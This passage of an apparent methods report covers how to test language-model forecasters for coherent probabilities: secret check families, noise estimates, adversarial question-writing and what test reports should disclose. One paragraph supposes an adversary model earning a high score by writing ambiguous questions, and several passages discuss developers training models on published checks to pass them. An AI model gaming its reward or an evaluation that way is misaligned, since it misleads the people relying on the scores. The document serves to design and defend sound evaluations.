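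The private families should go beyond the obvious ones. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) uses three kinds of Dutch-book test, which correspond to the Paraphrase, Consequence and Negation checks. A developer would probably think of these first. Paleka and colleagues suggest a less obvious check, in which the tester asks for the probabilities of two events and, separately, which is more likely. Andrews describes checks on choices instead of probabilities. For instance, a model that picks basket X when it could have afforded basket Y should not later pick Y when X would have cost less.

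Drawing families at random makes it harder to prepare for the test. Suppose the tester has 12 families and the developer has trained the model on eight of them. If the tester draws three, there is about a 25% chance that the model has trained on all three. If the tester draws six, the chance falls to 3%. The tester should draw the families after the developer has finalized the model.

The tester can also include some published families and compare the results. If a new model has far fewer violations on published families than on private ones, and older models had about as many on both, the developer has probably trained the new model on the published checks or something close to them.

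Secrecy makes it harder for others to trust the result, since they can't tell whether the tester chose questions to make a model look good or bad. An independent reviewer could inspect the private questions. The tester could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the question file before the test and release the file afterwards, so anyone could confirm that the questions hadn't changed. Once released, the questions can't be used again as a secret test, but testing a commercial model through its developer's servers may reveal them to the developer anyway.

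### Keeping sessions separate and measuring noise

A new session hides the model's other answers from it only if the system doesn't remember past conversations, so the tester should turn memory off. Only the question should change from prompt to prompt. Andrews advises giving the model the same role throughout, such as a weather forecaster, because different roles might reasonably lead to different answers. Even small changes in wording can matter. In the stock experiment, forecasts for the next day were significantly more coherent when the introduction mentioned the next three days instead of the next two.

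The tester also has to repeat some questions to measure noise, but can save money by repeating them for only some models. Andrews and Sarkar asked their main model every question five times and the other 14 models once.

### Requiring informative answers

Even a private set of linked questions can't catch a forecaster that is certain of one fully specified outcome, so the tester also needs questions with known outcomes. Those outcomes should have occurred after the model's training data ended, and the questions should look just like the unresolved ones.

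News articles are a convenient source of questions, but they mostly report things that happened, so the answer to most of these questions is "yes". Paleka and colleagues corrected for this by changing a name or place in some questions, for example replacing Tesla with Ford in a question about a software upgrade. A language model with web access then looked up the outcomes, with an error rate below 5% in their tests.

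A tester can ask the same kind of question about near and distant events. Andrews and Sarkar asked their main model about one-day returns two, five and ten years ahead, and found average profits of 0.0080, 0.0070 and 0.0077. Nobody can score those forecasts for accuracy yet, but a tester can score forecasts of the next day's return. Good accuracy on near events is only partial evidence of accuracy on distant ones, since a model may forecast next week much better than it forecasts 2035.

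Dragonevskiy's informativeness score identifies answers close to 50%, but a cautious answer may be right when there is little evidence. Dragonevskiy describes the option of letting the model give a lower and an upper probability, so that it can express ignorance honestly with a wide range. The answers avoid a guaranteed loss if at least one coherent forecast fits inside all the ranges. A model could always pass by answering "0% to 100%", so the tester would also have to report how wide the ranges were.

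### Searching for failures

Random questions are an inefficient way to find rare failures. Fluri and colleagues showed this in 2023 with the chess engine Leela. They used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly altered a group of positions and kept those where Leela's rating of the position changed most when they rotated or reflected the board. The table shows the share of positions with a rating change above each level, for random positions and for three runs of the algorithm.

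| Difference in rating | Random | First run | Second run | Third run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 0.05 | 15.0% | 8.9% | 8.8% | 8.5% |
| More than 0.1 | 3.8% | 3.7% | 3.8% | 3.7% |
| More than 0.25 | 0.4% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| More than 0.5 | 0.05% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| More than 0.75 | 0.01% | 0.09% | 0.2% | 0.08% |

Fluri and colleagues report that the algorithm found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling, which matches the first run's result for differences above 0.75. However, it found fewer small differences than random sampling. The search is useful for finding the worst failures, but its results don't measure how often failures happen in ordinary use.

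The researchers found a similar contrast in law. They used a small language model to predict, from the facts of 500 cases from the European Court of Human Rights, whether there had been a violation of human rights. When they paraphrased a randomly chosen fact, the prediction changed only if it had been close to 50%. When they paraphrased the fact to which the model gave the most weight, half of the "no violation" predictions changed to "violation", while only 7% changed the other way. They checked by hand that the paraphrases kept the meaning. Finding the most heavily weighted fact required access to the model's internals, which outside testers of commercial models rarely have.

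### A model that writes new checks

Paleka and colleagues propose automating the search with an adversary, a second model that tries to write consistency checks the forecaster will fail. Their main purpose is to stop a model from learning a fixed list of checks during training. Andrews suggests something similar, with the second model using the forecaster's earlier violations to choose new problems.

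The adversary could read a sample of the forecaster's answers, guess where it is weak, and write new sets of related questions. If the forecaster was inconsistent about interest rates, for example, the adversary could write more questions linking interest rates to inflation. A separate verifier would discard the faulty sets, and the forecaster would answer the rest in separate sessions.

Neither paper tests this proposal. Dragonevskiy's learned trader comes closest, but it chose among bets that a program had already built. A model that writes questions could earn a high score by writing ambiguous ones, because a forecaster may give different answers to two questions that only appear equivalent. The verifier therefore shouldn't share the adversary's reward, and humans should read the sets with the largest violations. The tester should also keep a random sample to estimate how often the forecaster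 fails, and report failures found by the adversary separately.

### What the procedure can't prevent

Published tests may end up in training data. Paleka and colleagues released their code and data, including 3,000 checks on events up to 2028. A model can't memorize the outcomes, because nobody knows them yet, but it can learn the relations being checked and how the questions are worded. Developers also have a reason to train on such checks, since Pres and colleagues argue that consistency training would fix faults that ordinary training misses.

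New wordings help, but they make scores harder to interpret. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that paraphrasing multiple-choice questions lowered models' accuracy significantly but left their ranking fairly stable. Some of the drop could be due to paraphrases that were harder than the original questions or slightly wrong, and the paper acknowledges that its paraphrases need more validation. It argues for replacing fixed benchmarks with ones that keep changing.

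An adversary can become predictable too. If it always comes from the same model and uses the same instructions, its questions will have a recognizable style, and a developer who can run the test many times can train against it. Changing the adversary between rounds and limiting the number of attempts would slow this down.

Questions may become stranger as a tester works harder to hide the relation between them. Some important questions are also unsuitable for any of these checks, which assume that asking a question doesn't affect the answer. Fluri and colleagues point out that a forecast can change the outcome it predicts. If a warning about a bank failure leads customers to withdraw their money, the probability of failure depends on whether people hear the forecast.

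No finite set of questions can prove that a model is coherent in general. Even if the linear program finds no violation in the answers so far, the model's next answer may create one. If a model passes 300 randomly drawn sets without a violation, the tester can be 95% confident that it would fail fewer than about 1% of sets drawn in the same way. This bound doesn't apply to kinds of question that aren't in the pool.

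### What a test report should disclose

Readers need enough detail to judge whether a model could have anticipated the test. Andrews and Sarkar provide a good example, because they describe their prompts, settings and failed requests. A full report would disclose:

- **The system tested.** This includes the model version, provider, date, settings and any access to memory or the web. Andrews and Sarkar also note which providers didn't let them set the temperature.
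- **The questions.** The tester should print the published prompts in full. For private questions, the report should give the number of families, the rule for drawing them, and the name of anyone independent who inspected them.
- **How the tester obtained each probability.** In one of Dragonevskiy's formats, the answers had a correlation with those in other formats as low as 0.02. A filter for unusable answers missed the problem, and only a comparison between formats revealed it.
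- **Missing answers.** Andrews and Sarkar had to retry 4,114 of 345,500 requests to their main model, mostly because of rate limits and provider errors. Dragonevskiy excluded 27% of the question groups for SmolLM3.
- **Faulty relations.** The report should say how many sets humans checked, how many were wrong, and whether anyone reread the sets that the model failed.
- **The scoring rule.** A profit means something only if the report gives the limit on the total stake. *From Prompts to Posteriors* avoids the issue by treating a Dutch book only as a yes-or-no test.
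- **Results for each family.** An overall median can hide large violations on one relation. Each result needs a noise estimate, an informativeness score and, where outcomes are known, a Brier score.
- **Decisions made in advance.** Dragonevskiy wrote down the pass thresholds before each experiment but kept the files in the project's own folder, so readers have to trust the dates. Depositing the thresholds with an outside registry would solve this.
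- **Training on consistency.** The report should say whether the developer trained the model on consistency checks, and on which ones. If the developer won't answer, the report should say that too.
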